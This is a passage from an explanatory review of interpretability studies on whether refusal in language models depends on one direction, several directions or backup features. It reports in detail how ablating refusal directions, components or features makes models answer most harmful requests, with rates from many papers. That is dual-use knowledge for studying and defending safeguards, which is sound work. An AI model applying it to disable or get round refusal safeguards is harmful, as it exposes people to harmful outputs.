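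Layers also differ in when they write along the refusal direction. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, and many wrote along the direction only on harmful prompts. MLP layers tended to write along it on both harmful and harmless prompts. An MLP layer may therefore add to the total without being able to replace an attention layer whose contribution depends on whether the prompt is harmful.

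### Do later components rebuild the signal?

The original experiment cannot show whether the model would have repaired the signal if later components had been able to. Siu's team came closer to testing this by leaving every component after the chosen point able to write along the direction. With all earlier components muted, the four models still gave harmful answers to 83–96 per cent of the test prompts. Later components evidently rebuilt too little of the signal to restore refusal in most cases.

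In a comment on the April 2024 post about the single direction, Arditi similarly wrote that the ablation matters only in "a narrow / localized region of layers", and that the team erased the direction everywhere because this was simpler. The near-total loss of refusal in the 2024 experiments therefore does not seem to depend on suppressing repairs throughout the network.

Experiments by Frank suggest why repair might be weak. In each of three models, Frank identified a head partway through the network that appears to trigger refusal, and several later heads that amplify the signal. The trigger head contributes little directly to the output, less than 1 per cent of the direct effect in Qwen3 8B. Removing it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing the name movers increased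 the contributions of the backup heads. If the later refusal heads depend on the earlier ones, they are unlikely to compensate for their loss.

The worked example is therefore too optimistic in treating each head's contribution as fixed. Removing an early head could also reduce what the later heads write, so that the total falls by more than that head's own share. But Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 requests without its trigger head, which suggests the surplus is large enough to cover some of these additional losses. None of these experiments rules out every form of repair, and later work reports backup features that stay inactive until others are removed.

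Refusal can also fail in the later layers that read the refusal direction, even when the earlier components that write to it are intact. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six models on 100 harmful examples each, which removed almost all refusal. They could restore it by replacing the damaged model's activations at a certain depth with those of the original, so the later layers could still produce a refusal when they received the right input. Refusal also collapsed when the team froze the layers up to that depth and repeated the training. In Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from at least 92 per cent to at most 1 per cent, although the first 18 of the 32 layers had not changed. Training is a harsher test than ablation, since it teaches the remaining layers to comply. Still, the result shows that having extra early components that write to the direction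 does not preserve refusal if later layers stop acting on what they write.

### Is a third of the components few or many?

Siu's team describe their sets as sparse and conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded". They have a good case, because 10 to 13 components account for nearly all of the effect, and in two models the others account for almost none of it. The sets are also fairly stable. When the researchers broke ties between equally unimportant components at random, 8 to 12 components, depending on the model, appeared in every run.

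The sets may even be larger than necessary. With a looser cutoff, the procedure returned only 7 components in Phi and Mistral. Compared with the usual setting in the same series of runs, the share of prompts that got harmful answers fell from 92 to 74 per cent in Phi and from 86 to 73 per cent in Mistral. The paper describes its results as stable to within about five percentage points across all settings, but its figures for this cutoff show larger drops in these two models and in Qwen.

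Muting fewer components can also do less damage. In Phi-4-mini, muting every component before the chosen point lowered scores by 22 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 28 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K. Muting only the chosen set lowered them by about 2 points and 1 point. Some of the components outside the set presumably write information along this direction that the model uses for other purposes. However, the narrower intervention also left out about half of the direction's coordinates, which may explain part of the difference. In the other three models, the differences were small.

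Redundancy, however, depends on how many parts have to fail before the behaviour does, and a third to a half of the components is a lot, since each attention layer contains many heads and each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. By comparison, the circuit for names in GPT-2 small, a standard case of redundancy, contains only 18 per cent of that model's heads. Siu's team also found redundancy during its procedure. On 55 to 73 per cent of the steps, at least two components were practically tied for least important. In Phi, nine components appeared in some runs but not in others, so different combinations worked about equally well.

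But counting layers probably exaggerates how widespread refusal is. Frank removed most refusals in Phi-4-mini by ablating ten heads, far fewer than the chosen layers contain. Ablating a head also removes everything else that later components might read from it, so the two methods are not equivalent. Together, the results suggest that a limited and identifiable part of the network assembles the refusal signal, with enough spare capacity to survive small losses but not the loss of most of its main contributors at once.

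### Which claim about redundancy is at stake

The single-direction result cannot contradict the claim that other components can compensate for a lost head or layer, because erasing a direction prevents every component from compensating along it. The evidence from head ablation mostly supports the claim for refusal too. The main exception is the single head in Llama-2 7B, where it's unclear whether refusal failed because of what the head stopped writing or because of what it wrote instead.

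The single-direction result can contradict the claim that when one direction is removed, the model carries the behaviour along another. In the models that Arditi's team tested, this mostly did not happen, except where a system prompt told the model to avoid harmful content. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to create this kind of redundancy. The method erases all the refusal directions found so far while the model trains on harmful prompts, so the model has to learn a new, independent one. This would be unnecessary if ordinary safety training already produced directions that could replace one another.

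The debate began with the strong claim that no small part of a network is indispensable to a behaviour. This claim covers both attention heads and directions, and it is false if a direction counts as a part, because refusal does not survive the loss of one direction. But a direction is small only relative to the number of dimensions, since it can involve a third or more of the network's components.

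It is also unclear whether other behaviours commonly have redundant channels, since the self-repair studies did not erase directions. Wang ran such a test on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace, a channel only one dimension wider than the refusal direction, destroyed 82 to 96 per cent of this ability in six models. One of the six was GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers first found backup heads.

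## Is there only one refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction by subtracting one average from another. This yields one direction for each place in the network and doesn't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for other directions in seven chat models and found a range of them in each.

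### Searching instead of averaging

The search uses gradient descent, starting from a random direction and leaving the model's weights unchanged. At each step, the researchers intervene with the direction, measure how far the model's output is from the output they want, and adjust the direction slightly to reduce this error. They repeat this until the error stops falling. They trained the direction on 1,184 harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones.

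To count as a refusal direction, a direction had to have two properties. Adding more of it should steadily raise the model's probability of refusing. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests. The 2024 experiments used the same tests for sufficiency and necessity, but the search now aims for directions that pass them.

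The error has three parts. The first is large if the model assigns a low probability to a prepared answer to a harmful request when the direction is erased. The second is large if the model assigns a low probability to a prepared refusal of a harmless request when the direction is added. The third measures how much erasing the direction changes the model's output on harmless requests. A difference in means has no such safeguard, because it includes any difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, whether or not it has to do with refusal.

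To check whether the search needs both of its first two parts, the researchers trained a direction in Llama 3 8B only to cause refusal, not also to remove it when ablated. Ablating this direction produced harmful answers only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for directions trained to do both. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

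Across the seven models (two Gemma 2, four Qwen 2.5 and one Llama 3), ablating the trained direction removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means. The two methods' success rates on JailbreakBench, scored by an automatic judge, never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points. Their side effects differed more, as these TruthfulQA scores show.

| Model | Unaltered | Difference in means ablated | Trained direction ablated |
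|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The trained directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40 per cent on average, though by very little in Qwen 2.5 3B. Some of the drop that Arditi's team found must therefore come from other information in the difference-in-means direction, since a drop caused entirely by removing refusal would be the same for any direction that removes refusal equally well. The rest may be inseparable from refusal, or a better search might reduce it further.

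### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It is built from N basis vectors, each of length one and at right angles to all the others, and it contains every sum

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is above zero.

In two dimensions, one can draw b₁ on a sheet of paper as an arrow pointing right and b₂ as an arrow pointing up. The cone is the quarter of the sheet between them, so it includes every arrow that points right, up or in between. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give the direction (0.6, 0.8). In three dimensions, the cone is shaped like the corner of a room.

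A negative weight on b₁ would subtract that arrow, which makes refusal less likely, so a sum with one negative weight would push refusal both up and down. Such a sum would also be of little use in ablation. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation of (4, 4). Erasing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is about 14 per cent as long as the original activation. Erasing (−0.6, 0.8), which lies outside the cone, leaves (4.48, 3.36), which is only about 1 per cent shorter than the original.

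To find a cone, the researchers repeatedly sample many directions from it, average their errors, and adjust the basis vectors to reduce that average. They also include the basis vectors' own errors, because these vectors form the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. They then make the basis vectors perpendicular again so that the search doesn't return the same direction several times.

The researchers chose to require perpendicular directions, and refusal itself may not be organised that way. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) criticises this requirement and looks instead for several closely related directions, many of which are moderately or strongly aligned with one another. The number of dimensions in a cone is therefore the number of perpendicular directions that a search could fit, which may differ from the number of parts that refusal has.

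### How many dimensions?

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the least effective directions became much weaker as the dimension grew. Some of the larger cones therefore only loosely meet the strict definition, which requires every direction in a cone to control refusal. When the search found no basis in which every vector worked, they kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best.

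Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the decline was faster in small models than in large ones. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more perpendicular directions that control refusal. The stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Causing refusal was easier than removing it. Even in the larger cones, nearly all the directions still caused refusal.

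In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective when the cone had five dimensions. The researchers also sampled several directions from each of this model's cones and scored each prompt by the most effective one. This score rose with the number of dimensions but levelled off at four. With only a few samples, the four-dimensional cone also did better than repeated random outputs from the model with a single direction erased, which suggests that different directions work best on different prompts. With many samples, the randomness of the outputs mattered more than the choice of direction.

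Five dimensions are still only about 0.1 per cent of the stream in the largest Qwen model. The cones are evidence that more than one direction controls refusal, but they are compatible with refusal being concentrated in very few dimensions.

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) repeated the cone search and erased one, three or five directions at once. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received answers an automatic judge rated harmful.

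| Model | Difference in means | One cone direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51% | 52% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7% | 23% | 28% | 34% |

The additional directions made little difference in most of these models, which is consistent with their being alternative ways of disrupting the same process. Qwen 3 8B is harder to explain, because erasing a single direction never removed most of its refusals. Erasing five directions that Winninger found by another method raised the share of refusals removed to 73 per cent, while erasing up to ten random directions had no effect. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on more than one direction.

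But most of Winninger's extra directions failed the addition test. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth caused few or no refusals. The directions that failed contribute to refusal but are not refusal directions in Wollschläger's sense. Winninger was unsure whether this asymmetry comes from the model or from a mistake in the implementation.

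### Does the model use these directions?

Ablation seems to rule out the possibility that a search for directions that affect refusal finds some the model does not ordinarily use. Ablating a direction subtracts only the activation along it, so it would change nothing if harmful requests never produced any.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how intervening on a direction can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The paper is about activation patching along directions found by gradient descent, but the same arithmetic applies to ablation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Harmful requests change the first, but later layers don't use it. The second could affect the output, but requests normally leave it at zero. A harmful request gives (2, 0). Erasing the diagonal direction subtracts (1,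 1) and leaves (1, −1), so the second coordinate now has a value that it doesn't normally have. If that value prevents refusal, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the diagonal direction to refuse.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases inside MLP layers and argue that the residual stream, where the cones are, is less prone to them. It may not be immune, though. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a residual-stream direction that reduced a logit difference by 141 per cent, while replacing the entire vector reduced it by 124 per cent. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole vector may be doing more under intervention than it does normally. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with Makelov's interpretation of the original cases. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they attribute the cases to the way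 the directions were trained and evaluated, and argue that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition.

Wollschläger and colleagues respond to the general worry by noting that some inputs do change how strongly activations point along one of their directions. This doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when it refuses an ordinary harmful request.

The directions in a cone might also be variations on a single one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a vector v₀ has no effect on later layers, then adding v + v₀ has roughly the same effect as adding v. Many directions that look different could therefore owe their effect to one shared component. Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness,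 but not refusal. In one case, two vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions had similar effects, which could also happen if neither had much effect.

A calculation shows how one direction could produce a cone. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's value along a direction m, and that m runs through the middle of an N-dimensional cone. Ablating one basis vector then removes 1/N of that value, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Ablating a random direction from the five-dimensional cone removes about 71 per cent on average. Experiments by Siu's team suggested, very roughly, that refusal fails once its signal falls to about half. If so, ablating most directions in the five-dimensional cone would disable refusal, but ablating those near its edges would not.

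That resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues found, so the cones alone do not show that refusal has several separate mechanisms. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, similarly report that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, though several distinct directions work about equally well. Telling the two explanations apart requires a stricter test than checking whether directions are at right angles, such as testing whether ablating one direction changes how strongly the model expresses another.

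The method Wollschläger and colleagues used could also have made refusal look simpler than it is. They trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they produced by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The training favored directions that reproduce the original direction's effects, so it could have missed directions that affect refusal differently.

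### Directions that come from training

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by examining what safety training changes, instead of searching for directions with a chosen effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After training, the average harmfulness score of its replies to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

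The researchers compared activations before and after this training and fitted a formula, Wx + b, that predicts the new activation from the old activation x. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. They therefore split W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change.

The largest, called the dominant direction, predicted refusal well in the later layers. Erasing it removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and was associated with less refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and was associated with more refusal. Erasing a third stopped the model from refusing prompts produced by one jailbreak method but did not affect its refusals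 of other jailbreaks.

The smaller directions seem to work partly through the dominant one. When the researchers suppressed most of the smaller directions but not the dominant one, the activation's value along the dominant direction still changed, and the model refused less often.

Wollschläger and colleagues cite Pan's work as further evidence for several independent refusal directions, but the two sets of directions differ in what they control. Each direction in a cone is supposed to control refusal in general. In Pan's model, the dominant direction does this, while at least some of the smaller ones matter only for particular kinds of prompts. Pan's method also captures only what the additional training changed, so it can miss anything the model already used to refuse plainly harmful requests.

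Training may also explain why refusal occupies so few dimensions. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) took the activations of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on harmful requests and subtracted its average activation on harmless ones. Stable rank measures roughly how many dimensions these differences spread across, and is 1 if they all lie along one line. It was about 1 to 3 for each set of 60 prompts.

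Labunets's explanation is that the refusals used in training tend to begin the same way. If every example starts with the same word, training pushes the activations in similar directions. For the target words alone, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common.

To test this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varied the number of different opening words in the refusals from 1 to 16, and compared versions that refused at similar rates. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more dimensions and ablating a single direction reduced refusal less. The experiment covers only one small model and an artificial form of refusal, but it suggests that the number of dimensions depends partly on how developers write their training examples.

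## Do several directions mean several backup mechanisms?

Several directions can control refusal without any of them being a backup for the others. Researchers can test whether they are backups by removing them one at a time and then in combination to see how they work together.

### Parallel, series or threshold

Suppose three parts of a network, A, B and C, all contribute to a behaviour. They are parallel backups if any one of them can produce the behaviour alone. They are steps in series if B uses A's output and C uses B's output. Or each part might add to a total that has to reach a threshold, like the attention heads in the earlier worked example.

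| Arrangement | One part removed | Two parts removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups in parallel | No change | No change | Behaviour ends |
| Steps in series | Behaviour ends | Behaviour ends | Behaviour ends |
| Contributions to a threshold | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour weakens further | Behaviour ends |

On a single prompt, the total either reaches the threshold or doesn't. But some prompts produce a stronger signal than others, so each removal pushes more prompts below the threshold, and the refusal rate falls gradually.

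Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar arrangements as logic gates. An OR gate works if any input is present, an AND gate needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate sums them. Researchers usually look for circuits by removing connections from an intact model. The paper shows that this method misses some inputs to OR gates, because removing just one changes nothing. Restoring connections to a disrupted model finds the inputs to OR gates but misses some inputs to AND gates, because restoring just one isn't enough. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions.

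### Why a cone is not a set of backups

Wollschläger and colleagues trained their cones so that ablating any single direction would make the model answer harmful requests, and in the smaller cones it mostly did. If the directions were backups for one another, ablating one would have changed nothing, because the others would still have made the model refuse.

Like the single-direction result, this counts against backups elsewhere in the network, except on the prompts that the model still refused. On those prompts, a backup may have taken over, or the ablation may have removed too little of the signal.

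The search could not have found a pure backup, because it rejects directions whose ablation has no effect, and ablating a backup has no effect while the main mechanism is working. A cone of any dimension is therefore not evidence of redundancy.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* similarly argues that any redundancy among the known refusal directions is "not functional". Its experiments on Llama 3 8B show what functional redundancy would look like. The researchers trained one version of the model with the method described earlier, over ten rounds that each added a new refusal direction. They trained a second version the same way, but in each round ablated only the latest direction instead of all those found so far.

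The two versions looked similar when the researchers added directions one at a time. In each, five of the ten directions made the model answer fewer than 80 per cent of harmless requests. But with all ten ablated, the first version gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of harmful prompts and the second to 97 per cent. The second version's rate of harmful answers rose steadily as the researchers ablated more directions, as the threshold arrangement predicts.

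The first version behaves as if it has parallel backups, but those backups may not be the directions on the list. The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to refuse in some way that directions do not capture. The comparison also shows that finding several directions that can each cause refusal is not enough to establish redundancy, and that an experimenter has to remove them together.

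### Directions that leave each other alone

The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles, which might suggest that they do separate jobs. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v does not change the value of an activation x along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

The middle term disappears because r·v = 0. But this holds only at the point of ablation, because a later layer can read along v and write along r.

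For example, suppose an activation has a value of 2 along v and 3 along r, and the next layer adds twice the value along v to the value along r. In the intact model, the value along r becomes 3 + 4 = 7. If an experimenter ablates v first, the next layer adds nothing and the value along r stays at 3. Ablating v therefore more than halves the value along r, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

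Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and ran the model on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the normal activation at some layer, x_v the activation there when the model runs with v ablated, and x_r the activation when it runs with r ablated. The directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

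cos(x, r) = cos(x_v, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x_r, v)

where cos is the cosine similarity. In other words, ablating one direction does not change how strongly the model expresses the other. To find such directions, the researchers added a penalty to their search for any change in these similarities, so the directions satisfy the definition only approximately. In Gemma 2 2B, the first direction they found and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other.

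Researchers repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of all the earlier ones. Ablating any one of the first few directions made the model answer harmful requests clearly more often than ablating a random direction did, but later directions had less effect. Ablating only the first direction led to harmful answers on roughly 36 per cent of prompts.

The researchers then ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The rate of harmful answers rose with each direction they added. With four directions, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction, and it rose more slowly after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. Those directions are probably the same signal at different depths, so ablating one would leave little for the others to remove.

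The results for the independent directions fit best with the idea that each one contributes toward a threshold for refusal. Ablating the first direction had a partial effect, but it would have had no effect if the directions were parallel backups and the full effect if they were steps in series. The training penalty also makes a simple chain unlikely, because it discourages pairs in which one direction drives the other.

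Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The experiment shows that refusal in this model depends on more than the value along the difference-in-means direction, since ablating an independent direction weakened refusal without changing that value much. But representational independence concerns how strongly the model expresses each direction, not how later layers use it, so a single later component could add up the values along all these directions and trigger refusal when the sum is high enough.

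Different directions might also matter for different prompts. If the model needed one direction to refuse requests about fraud and another to refuse requests about malware, ablating both would reduce refusals more than ablating either one alone. The overall percentages cannot distinguish this from a shared threshold, though results for each prompt might. The directions would not be backups in either case.

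### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could also have several directions because refusing takes several steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising that a request is harmful and producing a refusal are two such steps.

One study examined requests that the model handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect first whether a request is harmful, and then whether the model will answer it.

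Comparing activations at these two points gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. Adding either direction to harmless requests makes the model refuse, so the researchers needed another test to tell the directions apart.

The researchers asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, because a direction that simply triggered refusal would not produce "Certainly".

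The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding it also changed the answer about a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". The direction may just make negative words more likely, so the unchanged "No" about the cake does not show that the model's assessment stayed the same. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's blog post about the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One researcher agreed that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

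If recognising harm leads to refusing, disrupting either step should stop refusal, and disrupting the later step should leave the earlier one intact. Consistent with the second prediction, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, and that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harm. *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model replies.

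These findings show that the two signals can come apart, but not that one drives the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this more directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

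Each direction d is called a feature, and z measures how active it is. On any input, most z values are zero.

Yeo and colleagues separated features specific to certain kinds of harm from a small group that mattered for refusing harmful requests of every kind. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 51 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing random features reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent, although the random sets were a hundred times larger. The harm features therefore drive the refusal features, as we would expect if the two were arranged in series. About half of that activity remained, perhaps because the researchers kept only a small set of features and missed other sources.

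The two steps may also take place in different kinds of layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 models before and after chat training. Before this training, attention layers already carried a stronger signal of harm than MLP layers. Afterwards, MLP layers contributed most to refusal. Intervening on attention layers changed the model's tendency to refuse, but much less when the researchers restored the original outputs of later MLP layers. Attention layers therefore affect refusal largely through MLP layers.

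*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, also found that the model detects harm midway through the network and writes refusal later, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for harm. But when the researchers added the harm direction partway through, its effect on refusal words faded before the output. So in that model, a harm signal may be necessary but not sufficient for refusal.

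A model can have several directions for refusal and no redundancy if those directions are steps in series. Such a chain is more fragile than a single part, because a failure at any step prevents refusal.

### Features that wake up

The best evidence for true backups comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders on the same two models as Yeo's team to look for sets of features whose removal made the model answer a harmful request. They began with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that seemed to make little difference. This left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. With these features removed, Llama gave harmful answers to 70 per cent of 861 harmful prompts, and Gemma to 33 per cent.

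The researchers found that 77 of these features in Llama (70 per cent) and 1,656 in Gemma (65 per cent) were inactive on the prompts in question. The shares are similar, and the counts differ mainly because the search in Gemma covered far more features.

A silent feature has zero activity, so removing it should have no effect unless something switches it on. When the researchers removed only the active features rather than both kinds, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that removing the active features switches on some of the silent ones, which then sustain refusal.

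This matches the table's prediction for backups in parallel. On more than 200 prompts in Llama, refusal persisted when the active features were ablated, but not when both groups were. The initially inactive group also meets Ahmad and colleagues' condition for a true backup, because it becomes active only after an ablation.

As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen active features from each prompt. This produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so removing randomly chosen active features does not explain the effect. But the control does not test the silent features specifically. To do that, they would have had to remove the critical active features along with randomly chosen silent ones.

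They did observe silent features switching on. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active after the others were ablated, but about 97 per cent of those did so on the marker that opens the text. This is a strange place for a backup to refusal, because the marker carries no information about the user's request. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions. A feature that switches on at the marker must therefore be responding to the ablation, not to a harmful request, though it could still affect refusal because later positions can draw on the marker. Yeo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, excluded this marker from their analysis because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative.

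The evidence from Gemma is more convincing. Its silent features switched on at a wider range of positions, with only 16 per cent of their activity on the opening marker. Forcing these features to be active on harmless requests made Gemma's replies describe meditation as "potentially harmful", and at higher settings Gemma refused to discuss it. Llama produced only garbled sentences containing the word "no". At least some of the features in Gemma can therefore cause refusal, which a backup mechanism must be able to do.

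Prakash and colleagues write that, for this analysis, they removed the silent features alone and discarded every prompt on which this had no effect. But removing a true backup alone should have no effect, so this step would discard the clearest cases of redundancy. Their description may be wrong, or the remaining prompts may be poor examples of it.

They also found many features that depend on one another. In a later stage, they used a statistical model to find further features that interact with the first set. In Gemma, removing the first set silenced all the new features. In Llama, removing the new features silenced an average of 12 per cent of the active features in the first set and reduced the activity of the rest by 81 per cent. This is the opposite of compensation and resembles steps in series. Refusal in these models may therefore involve both a chain of dependent features and some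 backups.

The numbers of silent features also depend on which sparse autoencoder is used. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. When they trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features had a close match in a second run. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that others repeat their search with different autoencoders.

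Later work suggests that the problem is less serious for groups of features than for single ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared in other runs had little effect on the model's predictions and often responded to surface details such as punctuation. But together these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. About 31 per cent of the silent features that Prakash's team examined in Llama concerned punctuation or programming syntax, so some of them may be unstable too. The compensation could still be real even if another autoencoder would divide it among 20 features or 200, so the figures of 77 and 1,656 are not counts of separate backup mechanisms.

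### Many edits with the same result

*Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 audit by Eswar, Seth and colleagues, claims on different grounds that refusal is redundant. The researchers edited the weights of four chat models to make the models refuse more harmful requests. A model stores its weights in large tables, and each row produces one number in a layer's output. The researchers used two methods to identify rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests, and set the highest-ranked rows to zero.

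In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 per cent. The effect depended on which rows the researchers zeroed. With one method, the edited model refused 93 per cent of requests about crime, but zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer gave an average of only 26 per cent. The edited models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful, and the edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

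The two methods chose very different rows, yet both produced refusal. Of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1 per cent, only 3 to 6 per cent were in the top 1 per cent for both. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a "redundant subspace", and connect this to the several refusal directions that Wollschläger's team found.

A simple sum can produce the same result without any backups. Suppose a harmful request creates a push of 7 towards refusing, while ten rows each add 1 to the push towards complying. The model complies because 10 is more than 7. Zeroing any four rows reduces the push towards complying to 6, and the model refuses. One method might select rows 1 to 4 and another rows 5 to 8. The two sets share no rows, and zeroing either one makes the model refuse. But no row is a backup for another, because removing any row lowers the total by 1.

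The edits also remove support for *complying*, not for refusing. If the two sets backed each other up, zeroing one would have made no difference, because the other would have kept the model complying. The result suggests that many different small changes can disrupt compliance with harmful requests. It shows that there are many ways to make a model refuse, but not that an intact model has spare ways of refusing.

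Testing that would require removing the rows that support refusal. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any set of rows is necessary, but one of their comparisons is relevant. When they zeroed the most active rows instead, refusal of hateful requests fell from 49 to 12 per cent. They attribute this to the loss of rows that support refusal, though it could also reflect more general damage.

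*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tests whether a set of parts can sustain refusal by themselves and whether refusal can survive without them. The researchers examined about 261,000 connections between components and selected the 3,000 that seemed to contribute most to the refusal direction. The table shows how often the model refused 64 harmful prompts.

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
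| Intact model | 94% |
| Refusal direction erased | 6% |
| Only the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95% |
| Only the 3,000 connections ablated | 20% |

Ablating random sets of connections matched to the selected set barely changed the model's preference for refusing. The selected connections are therefore sufficient for refusal and, on most prompts, necessary. If a complete backup existed outside this set, the model would have kept refusing after the set was ablated. A partial backup may explain the remaining 20 per cent, or the ablation may have missed some of the main mechanism.

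The researchers kept these connections ablated and restored the normal value along the refusal direction at a single layer, which recovered 94 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. The connections evidently matter mainly because they supply this one signal. The experiment removed all 3,000 together, so some of them may be backups for others in the set.

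## Does one direction control every kind of refusal, in every kind of model?

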